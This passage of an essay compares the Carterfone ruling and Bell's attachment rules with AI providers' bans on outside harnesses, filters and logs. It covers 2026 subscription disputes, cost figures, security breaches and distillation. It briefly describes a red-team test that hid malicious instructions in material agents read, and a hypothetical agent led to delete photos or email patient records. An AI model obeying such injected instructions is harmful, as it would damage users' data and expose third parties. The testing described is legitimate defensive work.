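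The provider can go through the procedure twice, once for the person attaching the control and once for the person under it. If the control is acceptable from both positions, the provider can treat it like any other private use. If it is acceptable only from the position of the person attaching it, that person needs some authority beyond having paid for the account, such as a parent's legal responsibility for a young child or a workplace policy that the employees have seen. The provider can ask what that authority is before connecting the control.

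## Separate harmful devices from harmless ones

After the Hush-A-Phone ruling, Bell had to write a rule that admitted harmless devices and kept out harmful ones. Under its April 1957 tariff, Bell judged most devices by their effects but still barred any that connected electrically or joined a telephone line to another communications line, even if they were harmless. According to Tran, this was about the narrowest revision Bell could have made.

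Bell made exceptions for some large customers. A footnote in the Fifth Circuit's *Carter v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1966) lists them: railroads, pipeline and power companies, experimental satellite stations, NASA, and the armed forces if a service secretary certified a military need. Temin reports in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* that military bases connected their equipment without protective devices and television networks sent sound directly over Bell's lines, apparently without trouble. The tariff set no conditions under which other customers could connect their own equipment. Bell could answer that the exceptions were special cases in a controlled environment, but that would have been a reason to set conditions for everyone else.

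### How the Carterfone worked

Thomas Carter ran a two-way radio business in Dallas. His customers included oil companies with crews at drilling rigs and florists with delivery vans. According to *The Unraveling, Part 2* (2019), they kept asking for a way to talk by radio to someone on an ordinary telephone, without an operator relaying each message.

The Carterfone was a plastic cradle with a microphone and a speaker inside, wired to the radio at a base station. A driller who wanted to speak to the head office would call the base station by radio, and the operator there would dial the office on a normal telephone. When both were on the line, the operator laid the telephone's handset in the cradle, which passed each voice to the other side. The signals crossed as sound and by induction, so no wire ran between the Carterfone and the telephone.

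The radio had to switch between sending and receiving. A circuit in the Carterfone turned the transmitter on when the person on the telephone spoke and off when they stopped. The operator listened through a separate speaker, adjusted the volume and hung up when the conversation ended.

A customer who already had access to a radio tower paid $248 once for a Carterfone, while a Bell mobile telephone cost $50 to $60 to lease. According to *The Unraveling, Part 2*, Bell's mobile service did not reach roughly two-thirds of the country, and customers elsewhere sometimes waited years for it. The FCC found that from 1959 through 1966, Carter's company made about 4,500 Carterfones and sold 3,500 to dealers and distributors in the United States and abroad.

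The Carterfone met the 1957 tariff's condition about electrical connections, but the tariff still barred it because the device joined a telephone line to a radio system. Customers began returning their Carterfones after Bell warned users that they could lose telephone service, according to the Wireless History Foundation.

### From the antitrust suit to the FCC

In November 1965 Carter sued AT&T and the General Telephone Company of the Southwest under the antitrust laws, alleging that they were using the tariff to protect their own mobile telephones from competition. In *Carter v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1966), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas sent the question of the tariff to the FCC, which had the technical expertise, and kept the antitrust claims to decide later.

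The Fifth Circuit agreed, noting that a telephone company had to apply a valid tariff to everyone alike. If a court set the tariff aside only for the plaintiffs, Bell would have to keep serving them while disconnecting other Carterfone users.

The FCC's hearing began in April 1967 and lasted seven days, according to History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*. Oil and retail trade groups supported Carter. State regulators supported AT&T, and their national association warned that a ruling against AT&T would greatly raise administrative costs. Bernard Strassburg, the head of the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau, had come to think the ban was holding back computer use over telephone lines, and he used the case to reopen the whole policy.

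AT&T argued that Carter's firm was unstable and his device not useful. Temin recounts that Strassburg wanted to know exactly how the device would damage the network, and inconvenience to Carterfone users did not count as such damage. For example, the Carterfone did not work with some telephones, but that was a problem for its buyers rather than for the network.

The hearing examiner, Chester Naumowicz, gave a split decision in August 1967. The full Commission went further on June 26, 1968.

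| Question | Examiner, 1967 | Commission, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Carterfone meet a need? | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Did it harm the telephone system? | Not materially | No |
| Could Bell bar it in future? | No | No |
| Had the ban been unlawful in the past? | No, because the companies had not known that the device was harmless | Yes, from the start, because they barred it without regard to its effects |
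| Could Bell bar all customers' interconnecting devices? | Yes, because of the risk of serious harm to the network | No, only harmful ones |

The Commission's main objection was that the tariff barred "harmless as well as harmful devices". It saw no relevant difference between a cup on a mouthpiece and a device that joined two systems. Customers should be able to use either one unless it harmed the company's operations or made the telephone system less useful to others. The tariff was also discriminatory, because the telephone companies approved their own interconnecting equipment.

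Carter gained little from his victory. Gregson's *Thomas Carter* (2001) reports that Carter's business had shrunk from 100 employees to one and that he had sold his ranch. He later settled the antitrust suit. *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*, from History of Computer Communications, puts the settlement at $375,000, while Gregson puts it at about half a million dollars. AT&T's general counsel later conceded that it was "a fair question" whether the company could have avoided such a broad ruling by amending its tariff first.

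### Bell's two arguments about the system

AT&T's worry about divided responsibility had some basis. Suppose an office manager hears crackling on a call that goes through a Carterfone. The fault could be in the radio, the cradle, the telephone or the line, and she can't tell which. She will probably complain to the telephone company, which may send someone to look for a fault in a device it did not make and cannot repair.

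The FCC replied that AT&T had not shown why it needed to ban harmless devices to look after the system. It said one company did not have to supply all the interconnecting equipment, any more than one company had to supply every part of a space probe. The comparison is imperfect because a space probe's builder chooses the suppliers and can test the parts before launch, while Bell would have had no say in which devices its customers bought. But the FCC also said that Bell could set standards for those devices, which would give it some of the same protection. Bell would still have paid for some wasted repair visits, though it could have tried to recover that money from the customers concerned.

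AT&T feared that outside manufacturers would hold back improvements to the network. The FCC answered that the telephone companies could keep improving it and revise their standards to match. Manufacturers would then have to sell equipment that met the new standards. Customers with older devices would have to get them rebuilt or stop using them, which was a risk of owning their own equipment.

This is a good answer as long as the revisions are reasonable. But a company could also change a standard to break a competitor's device. A telephone customer could have complained to the FCC about that, while a customer whose AI provider does the same usually has no regulator to complain to.

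### What the telephone companies could still refuse

The ruling left the companies free to bar devices that actually caused harm and to set reasonable technical standards for the rest. In April 1968 an AT&T committee heard that equipment that opened the line for more than half a second could cut off a call, and that a call on a shared line might be billed to the wrong customer. Temin considers these hazards minor, but they are specific enough for engineers to test for and manufacturers to prevent.

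In July the telephone companies asked the FCC to delay the ruling, partly because they feared that customers would install harmful devices. The FCC's Common Carrier Bureau pointed out that another part of the tariff already barred customers' equipment from interfering with the service, required customers to correct any interference the company reported, and let the company disconnect those who broke the rules. The FCC (1968) granted the delay anyway, over two dissents, and confirmed its decision in September. AT&T's next tariffs let customers attach their own equipment only through a connector that the company supplied.

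A later case applied the ruling to the Phonemaster 1040, a device much like a filter that let telephone subscribers restrict outgoing calls to chosen area codes or exchanges. California's utilities commission first found that the device did no harm to the network, but then required customers to use it with the telephone company's connector. The commission said the device's design "could" cause noise, misdirected calls and wrong bills. It also mentioned two faulty installations, power supplies that had not passed a safety laboratory's tests, and the need for maintenance.

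The Supreme Court of California unanimously annulled that decision in *Phonetele, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (1974). It read the Carterfone ruling as requiring actual or probable harm to the network as a whole, and the commission had found only that harm was possible. Some of the defects were also easy to fix, and the manufacturer had already offered to use an approved power supply. Witnesses had described some potential for damage, so the court did not declare the Phonemaster harmless and left the commission free to look at the evidence again. In the meantime, customers could use the device without paying extra for a connector.

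The court also noted that the telephone companies sold similar devices and lost revenue when a customer's device prevented calls.

### Three questions about a ban on AI controls

The Carterfone ruling suggests three questions to ask about a provider's ban:

1. Does the ban cover harmless controls as well as harmful ones? If it names a type of software and not an effect, it probably does.
2. Does the provider allow itself the same function? If so, the function alone can't be the harm, and the provider has to explain what is different about the outside version.
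3. Could a standard do the work of the ban? If the provider can describe the harm precisely, it can usually also describe what a control must do to avoid it.

A broad ban is sometimes reasonable even though it covers harmless cases. A provider that forbids shared passwords stops some people from connecting useful tools, but it may be unable to distinguish those tools from someone who has stolen the password. The provider should still look for another way to allow the harmless cases, such as a separate key that the customer can cancel. The FCC did not face this problem, because engineers could examine a Carterfone and find out what it did.

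Suppose a veterinary practice uses an AI agent, run by a provider, to answer emails from pet owners. The agent sends about 150 emails a day, about ten of which mention a drug dose. The practice manager wants to attach a program that holds those emails until a vet has read them. The provider's terms forbid any outside software that "intercepts, delays or alters" the agent's actions.

The ban covers the vets' program and much more dangerous ones. A program that altered the agent's instructions to get round a limit on bulk email could flood strangers with spam, and the provider should refuse it. The vets' program only holds back messages that the practice would otherwise send to its own clients. It could still affect the provider's other customers if the agent kept each task open on the provider's computers while a message was held. If the vets went home at six, ten unfinished tasks might take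 up computing capacity all night.

The provider also has its own approval setting, which holds every email until someone at the practice reads it, so the provider can't object to delay itself. It can fairly say that its setting closes each task properly and that its engineers can repair the setting when it fails. Those are good reasons to examine how the vets' program works. But the provider's setting would suit this practice poorly, because the staff would have to approve 150 emails a day to catch the ten that matter.

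The provider could replace the ban with four conditions for programs of this kind:

- The program connects with its own key, which the practice or the provider can cancel, and not with an employee's password.
- It saves a held email and closes the task within one minute.
- It labels each held email, so that the provider's support staff can see why the client did not receive it.
- If it can't read the agent's output, it holds everything and alerts the practice.

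The third condition deals with much of the divided responsibility. If a client complains that the agent never replied, the provider's staff can see from the label that they should send the practice to whoever made the program.

The fourth is there because the provider will change its service. The FCC's answer about obsolete telephone equipment applies here too, so the practice should have to update its program or disconnect it. But an outdated control can fail more dangerously than an outdated Carterfone. If a Carterfone stopped working with a new telephone, the operator would notice at once. The program, however, might let all ten emails through if the agent began to write doses in a format it did not recognise, while the vets assumed it was still checking them.

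If the program meets these conditions, the provider should allow it. If a trial shows that tasks stay open for hours, the provider can refuse that version and tell the practice what to fix. The provider should also specify which version it is allowing. The FCC left open the possibility that Carter had made some harmful Carterfones in the past, and a program's maker can change every copy overnight.

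## Test an AI provider's claims of harm

The California court in the Phonemaster case asked for evidence of actual or probable harm, and it is reasonable to ask the same of an AI provider that refuses a control.

AI companies have made five main claims about outside software: that it overloads the service, creates security risks, weakens safeguards, helps competitors copy the model, and causes faults that nobody can diagnose. Much of the public evidence comes from a 2026 dispute over outside harnesses. A harness can keep a model working day and night, and it may compete with the provider's own product. Most filters and logs do neither, so evidence against harnesses may not apply to them.

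### The dispute over outside harnesses

A monthly Claude subscription is much cheaper for heavy users than paying by use through the API. By the start of 2026, many subscribers had connected their accounts to outside harnesses such as OpenCode and OpenClaw. Some of these harnesses identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

On January 9, 2026, Anthropic began to reject them. It gave no notice, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account of the dispute. It also banned some accounts by mistake and later restored them. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said the outside harnesses produced unusual traffic and sent Anthropic no telemetry (automatic technical reports), which made it harder to fix bugs, set rate limits and help users (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

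In February, Anthropic published terms that limited subscription logins to Claude Code and its own chat service. After developers protested, the company told them nothing was changing, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* (Engineer's Codex). By then, Anthropic had been enforcing the rule for about six weeks. In March, it sent legal demands to OpenCode, which removed its connection to Claude.

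Google took similar action in February against subscribers who had connected its Gemini models to OpenClaw. Some were paying $249.99 a month and lost access without warning, according to Analytics Insight's *Google Restricts Gemini AI Ultra Accounts Over OpenClaw OAuth Access*. Varun Mohan, who leads the Google coding tool involved, said that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reported that he accepted that some of these customers had not known they were breaking the rules, and promised them a way to regain access. The restrictions also disrupted some people's wider Google accounts, according to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026).

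On April 4 Anthropic stopped covering outside harnesses under its subscriptions, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use one if they paid by use, either through "extra usage" on their Claude account or through the API. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit equal to a month's fee.

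The API had stayed open the whole time, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) points out.

The rules kept changing. Later in April, OpenClaw's documentation reported that Anthropic's staff had allowed OpenClaw to use subscriptions again by working through Claude Code, according to the technology site KOCPC. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses and other automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. It paused the credit on June 15, the day the credit was due to start.

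An October 7 update to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that automated use of Claude Code on a subscription login still counts towards the subscription's ordinary limits. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* now lists two ways to use Claude. The user can supply an API key and pay by use, or OpenClaw can run Claude Code on the user's own computer and draw on the subscription. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page still forbids other developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or sending requests with their users' subscription credentials. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, some plans have also included monthly API credits since October, worth $100 or $200 for individuals on the more expensive plans.

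### What the usage figures prove

To prove overload, a provider would need to show how much of its capacity the outside harnesses used, and whether other customers waited less after it blocked those harnesses. Neither Cherny nor Mohan gave such figures when announcing the restrictions. The public numbers are estimates of what individual users consumed, priced at API rates.

InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) has the most useful comparison, between a German test of OpenClaw and Anthropic's own figures for Claude Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, and VentureBeat quotes a forum user on the cost of Claude Code.

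| Use | Cost at API prices | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average professional developer | $6 a day | Anthropic, in InfoWorld |
| Claude Code, 90 percent of team users | Under $12 a day | Anthropic, in InfoWorld |
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus, one day in January 2026 | $109.55 | A test by c't 3003, in InfoWorld |
| OpenClaw, running all day | $1,000 to $5,000 a day | An estimate in The Next Web |
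| Outside harness on a $200 monthly plan | $1,000 to $5,800 | An estimate in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* |
| Claude Code, heavy use | Over $1,000 a month | A forum user, in VentureBeat |

The c't 3003 test is the only measurement of an outside harness in the table, and it covered one day. Thirty such days would cost about $3,287 at API prices. That falls within the estimate of $1,000 to $5,800, if the estimate is monthly, and suggests that The Next Web's daily figure is too high for typical use.

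Even so, the cost problem was probably real. The Next Web also reports an estimate of 135,000 OpenClaw installations. If a tenth of them had used Claude as heavily as the German test did, their use would have come to about $1.5 million a day at API prices. Anthropic's costs would have been lower than its prices, but a $200 subscription covers less than two days of such use at those prices.

The forum user's figure is awkward for Anthropic because it shows that Anthropic's own harness can also use far more than a subscriber pays for. The load a harness creates depends on how long it runs and how efficiently it sends requests. A harness normally resends the whole conversation with every request, and the provider saves work by storing text it has already processed, which is called prompt caching. Claude Code makes good use of the cache, but many outside harnesses did not.

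Caching can greatly reduce what a user pays. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. OpenClaw lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A harness that sends a 100,000-token conversation 200 times in a day sends 20 million tokens. That input costs $80 without the cache and about $4 with it, not counting the charges for storing the text and for the model's answers.

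An outside harness can fix this. Cherny himself contributed changes that improved OpenClaw's caching. One developer said in a post on X, reported by InfoWorld, that careful settings had cut his consumption. A provider worried about waste could therefore publish a caching standard and admit any harness that meets it.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness and then locking out open-source competitors. He had joined OpenAI in February, so he was not a neutral witness, and he also credited Cherny with softening the change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Cherny replied that the reason for the change was "engineering constraints".

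Both motives may have played a part. A good way to tell them apart is to ask whether the provider treats its own harness the same as outside harnesses when they create the same load. The credit that Anthropic announced in May would have done this only partly. It would have covered both outside harnesses and Claude Code when run unattended by a script. But a person typing requests into Claude Code would have kept the generous subscription limits, while a person typing the same requests into an outside coding tool would have drawn on the credit.

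### When a price or a limit is enough

If the only harm is cost, the provider can remedy it by charging for the use. A customer who runs OpenClaw through the API for a day like the one in the German test pays $109.55, so the provider no longer loses money by allowing it.

Subscriptions already have usage limits, and one developer asked why it mattered which program a subscriber used to reach them. It matters because providers expect most subscribers to stay well below the limit. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $100 a month, for a total of $100,000, and the limit allows each of them $400 worth of use. If 50 subscribers reach the limit and the rest use $60 worth each, total use is $77,000, which the fees cover. If harnesses bring 300 subscribers to the limit and the rest still use $60 worth each, total use rises to $162,000, which exceeds the fees.

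The provider could lower the limit for everyone, but that would penalise people who use little. A separate meter for automated use is fairer, although some people pay much more under it than before. The developer Theo Browne estimated that the May credit would have cut the use available through some outside tools by a factor of 25. That is a reason to give customers proper notice, but they have no lasting right to buy something below cost.

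A price may not be enough when the provider runs short of computers, because a customer who pays in full can still slow everyone else down. A rate limit deals with that. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a minute and receives 9,000 from ordinary customers at its busiest time. If 500 harnesses each send ten a minute, they add 5,000, which is 4,000 too many. If the provider limits each harness to two a minute, they add only 1,000, and the service can handle them all. The provider could raise the limit overnight, when ordinary customers send fewer requests.

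Both remedies depend on the provider knowing which requests come from a harness. If a harness identifies itself as Claude Code, the provider can't meter it separately, so Anthropic had a good reason to block disguised harnesses in January. It had less reason to deny harnesses a way to identify themselves accurately and be charged a suitable price under the same subscription.

OpenAI made the opposite choice. Within days of the January block, OpenCode released a version that let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in it, with OpenAI's support. OpenAI later made similar arrangements with other outside harnesses. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes OpenAI as courting Anthropic's heavy users, so it may have been willing to lose money on them for a while. OpenAI's example shows that a large provider can allow such connections, but not that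 Anthropic had the capacity to do so in April. Developers in an online discussion that Peter Steinberger joined also could not find a clear statement of which outside programs OpenAI's permission covered.

A provider that relies on limits must also describe them honestly. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a US judge allowed customers to proceed with claims over Anthropic's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage".

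### The load from a filter or a log

A filter that deletes pupils' names before their questions leave the school adds no requests. A log on the user's own computer also adds none, because it copies text the user and the model have already exchanged.

Some filters increase usage slightly. One might add a 200-token instruction to each request, telling the model not to discuss gambling. For someone who sends 100 requests a day, that adds 20,000 tokens, which cost 8 cents at the price of Opus 5.5. Another filter might ask the model to check each of its answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 100 checks would cost about 40 cents a day, plus a little for the verdicts. These amounts are far below $109.55, and the customer can pay them.

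A badly designed filter can still increase the provider's load by defeating the cache. Suppose a filter replaces each client's name with a random code and chooses a new code every time it sends the conversation. The provider then receives different text each time and has to process it again, which could raise the $4 in the earlier example to $80. The filter's maker can avoid this by always using the same code for the same name.

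When someone builds a filter into a harness, the provider should determine which of the two is causing the harm before it objects. If the load comes from the harness, the provider can charge for that load or limit it without restricting the filter.

### Security

A security claim is strongest when an attachment could let an attacker into the provider's systems or other customers' accounts. The provider could prove such a claim with a past incident or a test that shows how an attacker would get in. If a browser extension exposes only the conversations of the person who installed it, the provider has a reason to warn that person but much less reason to forbid the extension.

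The breach at Cursor, whose AI coding tool works with several providers' models, shows how far damage from an intermediary can spread. Attackers first obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used to train and run models. The key gave them access to old records of coding agents' work. Some records contained credentials for other systems, and the attackers used these to get further into Cursor, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026).

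On October 29, 2026, the attackers placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reported that a copy remained available for about eleven hours and tried to give the attackers lasting access to users' computers. Cursor's *Security notice* said no more than 5,000 users were affected. The attackers also had access to the stored records of fewer than 0.05 percent of Cursor's users.

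This breach is good evidence that keeping logs is dangerous. Cursor's users had probably forgotten most of what their agents were doing in 2025, but the records were still there to steal. It is weaker evidence for refusing outside controls in general, because the damage was mainly to Cursor and its users, not to Anthropic's servers, and the breach started at an established AI company rather than with a customer's homemade filter.

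The case supports specific conditions. A monitor could remove credentials before saving anything, delete its records after 30 days, and connect with a key that the provider can cancel. Anthropic's rule against outside developers collecting or storing subscribers' login credentials is also specific, and a well-designed harness can comply with it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when it works through an existing Claude Code login, it never reads or stores that login.

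A provider will also find it hard to argue that agents are safe only on its own computers if it lets customers run them elsewhere. Anthropic began allowing this for some businesses in November, according to its *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026).

### Weakened safeguards

An outside harness can't remove safeguards that run on the provider's computers. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines certain cybersecurity requests, Anthropic can pass them to an older model, and OpenClaw's documentation shows that this also works for requests sent through OpenClaw with an API key. But other safeguards are part of the provider's harness. Claude Code, for instance, has protections against harmful actions, and an outside harness may have worse ones or none.

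To settle the matter, testers would run the same attacks against the same model in the provider's harness and in the outside one, and compare how many succeeded in each.

Anthropic commissioned half of such a comparison in July 2026. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working. The programmer Simon Willison reported that none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's automatic mode. This is good evidence that Anthropic's harness protects its users, but it doesn't show how much protection they would lose in OpenClaw, because the testers used Claude Code and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, instead.

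Who would be harmed depends on what the agent can access. If a hidden instruction makes an agent delete its user's holiday photos, the user took that risk by choosing the harness. If it makes the agent email a clinic's patient records to a stranger, the patients are harmed, and the clinic should have to show that its harness has adequate protection.

A provider's claim that a control weakens its safeguards makes little sense if the control only adds a restriction. A program that asks for approval before an agent sends an email leaves all the provider's safeguards in place. The program could weaken them only indirectly, for instance if staff relied on it and turned off the provider's own warnings, and the provider can test for that too.

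### Copying through intermediaries

A company can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Intermediaries make this harder to detect, because the provider sees requests from the intermediary and may not know who is behind them. Distillation harms the provider, which loses some of the value of its work. It can also harm the public if the copy lacks the original's safeguards.

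In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak*. The total is serious evidence of large-scale copying, but it averages only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. Heavy use of one account therefore proves little, and the provider would have to show that many accounts were working together.

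Anthropic also tried a secret method of detection. From March, Claude Code added a hidden marker to some requests, depending on the computer's time zone and where it sent its traffic. After an independent developer found the marker, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and the company removed it (Malwarebytes, *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic*, 2026). According to Noqta (2026), security researchers objected that it mostly caught legitimate developers whose employers sent traffic through a company gateway.

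That objection matters for outside controls, because a gateway is an obvious place for an employer or school to put a filter. A provider may mistake a school with 600 pupils behind one filter for a reseller with 600 customers. The school can remove the doubt by using its own API key and telling the provider what the gateway does. Anthropic already lets customers set up API keys for their own authorised users, as long as the key's owner pays for the use and doesn't resell it.

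A rule against copying can also block people who are testing for safety. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had been using Claude to compare models and test their responses on safety. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so Anthropic had reason to be suspicious. An independent auditor who sends 2,000 test questions and publishes the results is doing something different, and the provider should need evidence that the auditor is training a model on the answers before treating it like a competitor.

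### Faults that nobody can diagnose

Shihipar's complaint about missing telemetry resembles AT&T's worry about divided responsibility. When an outside harness fails, its user may blame Claude, and Anthropic's engineers may have no record of what the harness did. This can make more work for the provider's staff and damage its reputation. A fault does not harm the provider if it spoils only the user's own work and the user takes it to the maker of the harness.

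The provider should have good evidence for this claim in its support records. It could count the complaints traced to outside software and the hours its staff spent on them. The January explanation, as reported, included no such count. A fair comparison would also include faults in the provider's own harness. In July 2026 Claude Code had about 9,100 open issues on its public list, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). Many of those may be duplicates or suggestions, but faults are evidently not rare even when a provider keeps outsiders away.

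Outside developers can also supply missing telemetry. According to a technical study by Origin, Claude Code and Codex can both send technical records in a standard format to a computer that the customer chooses. The records include the versions of the harness and the operating system, but Claude Code's leave out the full output of the commands it runs. A provider could ask outside developers to have their harnesses produce similar records, and ask users to attach them to fault reports. It should not demand users' conversations without a good reason, since some people install a filter to keep private details from the provider.

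If mistaken complaints still waste some staff time, the provider can charge for it. For example, 400 such complaints a month at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $4,000, or 20 cents a month for each of 20,000 people using outside harnesses. A filter or log should usually cost less to support, because the customer can switch it off and see whether the fault disappears.

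## Choose between the provider's connector and open registration

A provider that has shown a real risk of harm must still choose between requiring its own connector and accepting any control registered as meeting published limits. American telephone customers had to use Bell's connector from 1969, until registration began to replace it in the late 1970s.

### The tariffs of 1969

In November 1968, after losing the Carterfone case, AT&T filed tariffs that dropped the general ban on attachments. Strassburg later testified that the company "went well beyond the requirements of Carterfone", according to History of Computer Communications. The new tariffs let customers connect almost any equipment, under conditions that the FCC described in *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968).

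| Customer's equipment | How it connects | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Data equipment, such as a computer terminal | By wire | Bell's own modem, or the customer's modem behind a Bell box; technical limits |
| Voice equipment, such as an answering machine | By wire | A Bell box; technical limits |
| Data or voice equipment | By sound or induction, outside the telephone | No box; technical limits from January 1970 |
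| Mechanical accessories | No electrical connection | No box and no technical limits |

The Carterfone and the Hush-A-Phone needed no box under these rules, but a customer's own modem did if it was wired to the line. Bell's own equipment did not need one. The box became known as a protective connecting arrangement, and the modem version was called a data access arrangement.

AT&T also kept control of the signals that run the network, such as those that dial a number, ring a telephone or register a coin. An ordinary telephone sends some of these signals, so customers still could not replace Bell's telephone with their own. AT&T said the signals had to stay compatible with its switching machines. It kept its old exceptions for some large customers and for customers in remote or dangerous places.

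Opponents argued that AT&T was again assuming harm without proof, because it barred all customers' dialling equipment, harmful or not. The FCC replied that the Carterfone ruling covered devices that people added to the telephone system, not replacements for part of it. The commission let the tariffs take effect on January 1, 1969, without approving them, and told its staff to hold technical conferences on what else should change.

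The US Justice Department asked for a formal investigation. The FCC refused in August 1969, in *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. (A.T. & T.), "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), although none of the conferences had yet taken place. The FCC's chairman explained that the staff had been arranging for outside experts to help. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented. He reported complaints that the boxes were hard to get, and said some people questioned whether Bell's charges were reasonable. He also thought the delay helped Bell by giving it time to prepare for competitors.

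### What the box did and who paid for it

The box protected the network against four problems, which appear in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970):

- Hazardous voltages could injure a repair worker or damage equipment.
- Excessively strong signals could spill into other people's calls.
- An unbalanced line, in which the two wires of a pair do not match electrically, could pick up noise or spread it.
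- Incorrect control signals could misdirect a call or cause a billing error.

A typical box passed the customer's signal through a transformer, so there was no direct electrical path to the line. The box also limited the signal's strength.

The arrangement helped both sides. As Temin explains, AT&T did not have to tell customers what they could attach, and it avoided the legal trouble of inspecting its competitors' designs. Manufacturers knew what electrical conditions to design for.

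The price of the connecting box caused more trouble than the technology. AT&T's chairman, H. I. Romnes, told company executives in September 1968 that he wanted connection to be "as simple and inexpensive as possible". But AT&T decided to charge each owner of outside equipment for the box. Its tariff committee reasoned that ordinary subscribers would otherwise pay for computer users' experiments.

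That reasoning is fair if the box is a convenience for the person who uses it. But Temin points out that if the box protected everyone's network, everyone might be expected to pay, and if it only calmed Bell's fears, Bell should have paid. The FCC did not concern itself with the price. Even a small charge could matter to someone with a cheap device. At $3 a month, for example, a box would cost $180 over five years, possibly more than the device itself.

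History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* traces the growth in protective boxes, partly from AT&T's court filing. In January 1972, customers were using just over 10,000 data access arrangements. By 1974 there were nearly 100 kinds of box, and by July 1978 about 1.16 million boxes were in use.

These figures show that many people wanted their own equipment enough to accept the box. They also suggest a weakness, since a manufacturer whose device suited none of the existing boxes presumably had to wait for AT&T to design another. AT&T's critics argued that cheaper and better protection was available, citing among their examples an arrangement AT&T itself had developed.

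Temin thinks the boxes would have attracted less criticism if AT&T had given them away. Competitors attacked them in antitrust suits. Litton Systems, which sold telephone equipment to businesses, won a $276.8 million judgment, and an appeals court affirmed it in February 1983. The trial court addressed the issues that followed in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1983).

### Whether the network needed the box

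The National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel of 15 outside experts, which reported to the FCC in June 1970. The panel included a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, an assistant vice president of AT&T and a member from United Utilities, an independent telephone group. The others worked for equipment makers, a railroad, research institutes, government agencies and other organisations.

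The panel found that uncontrolled connection would harm the network and that the limits in AT&T's tariffs had a sound technical basis. But it also found that engineers could describe the possible harms precisely enough for "people with normal technical competencies" to understand and act on them. It concluded that AT&T's box or a programme of published standards and enforced certification would give enough protection, alone or in combination. The programme would have to cover installation and maintenance as well as the equipment.

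AT&T's representatives had an obvious reason to defend the box, so the panel's acceptance of certification is stronger evidence than its acceptance of the box. The panel did not say which was better, but it saw no technical reason why either would greatly restrict innovation. It left the economic and social questions to others. It blamed much of the dispute on poor communication among telephone companies, users and manufacturers.

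In June 1972 the FCC and state regulators opened a joint inquiry into whether customers could supply their own protective equipment. The state regulators' national association and 17 state commissions investigated separately, using data they had to request from AT&T. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision.

In April 1973, the state regulators published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment. They concluded that the equipment had had "adverse effects to date on the quality of telephone service". Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the same data did not show a statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

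The FCC asked the more useful question, which was whether customer-owned equipment caused more faults than Bell's. An annual fault rate of 3% among customer-owned modems, for example, would justify a special restriction only if Bell's modems had a lower rate.

In 1974 the FCC considered an answering machine made by Phone-Mate, a different company from the maker of the Phonemaster. The machine ran on four batteries, but AT&T insisted that it needed a box. The FCC's side assumed that four batteries could not harm the network, but Phone-Mate had made a design error that could harm it in some circumstances.

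By the time the error was discovered, AT&T saw its position as absurd, and Phone-Mate did not want to publicise the mistake. History of Computer Communications recounts that the two companies agreed that AT&T would supply a protective circuit and Phone-Mate would build it into every machine. The case gave AT&T a good argument for testing devices that look harmless. But it also showed that a manufacturer could build the protection into its product, which removed the need for a separate box.

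### How registration works

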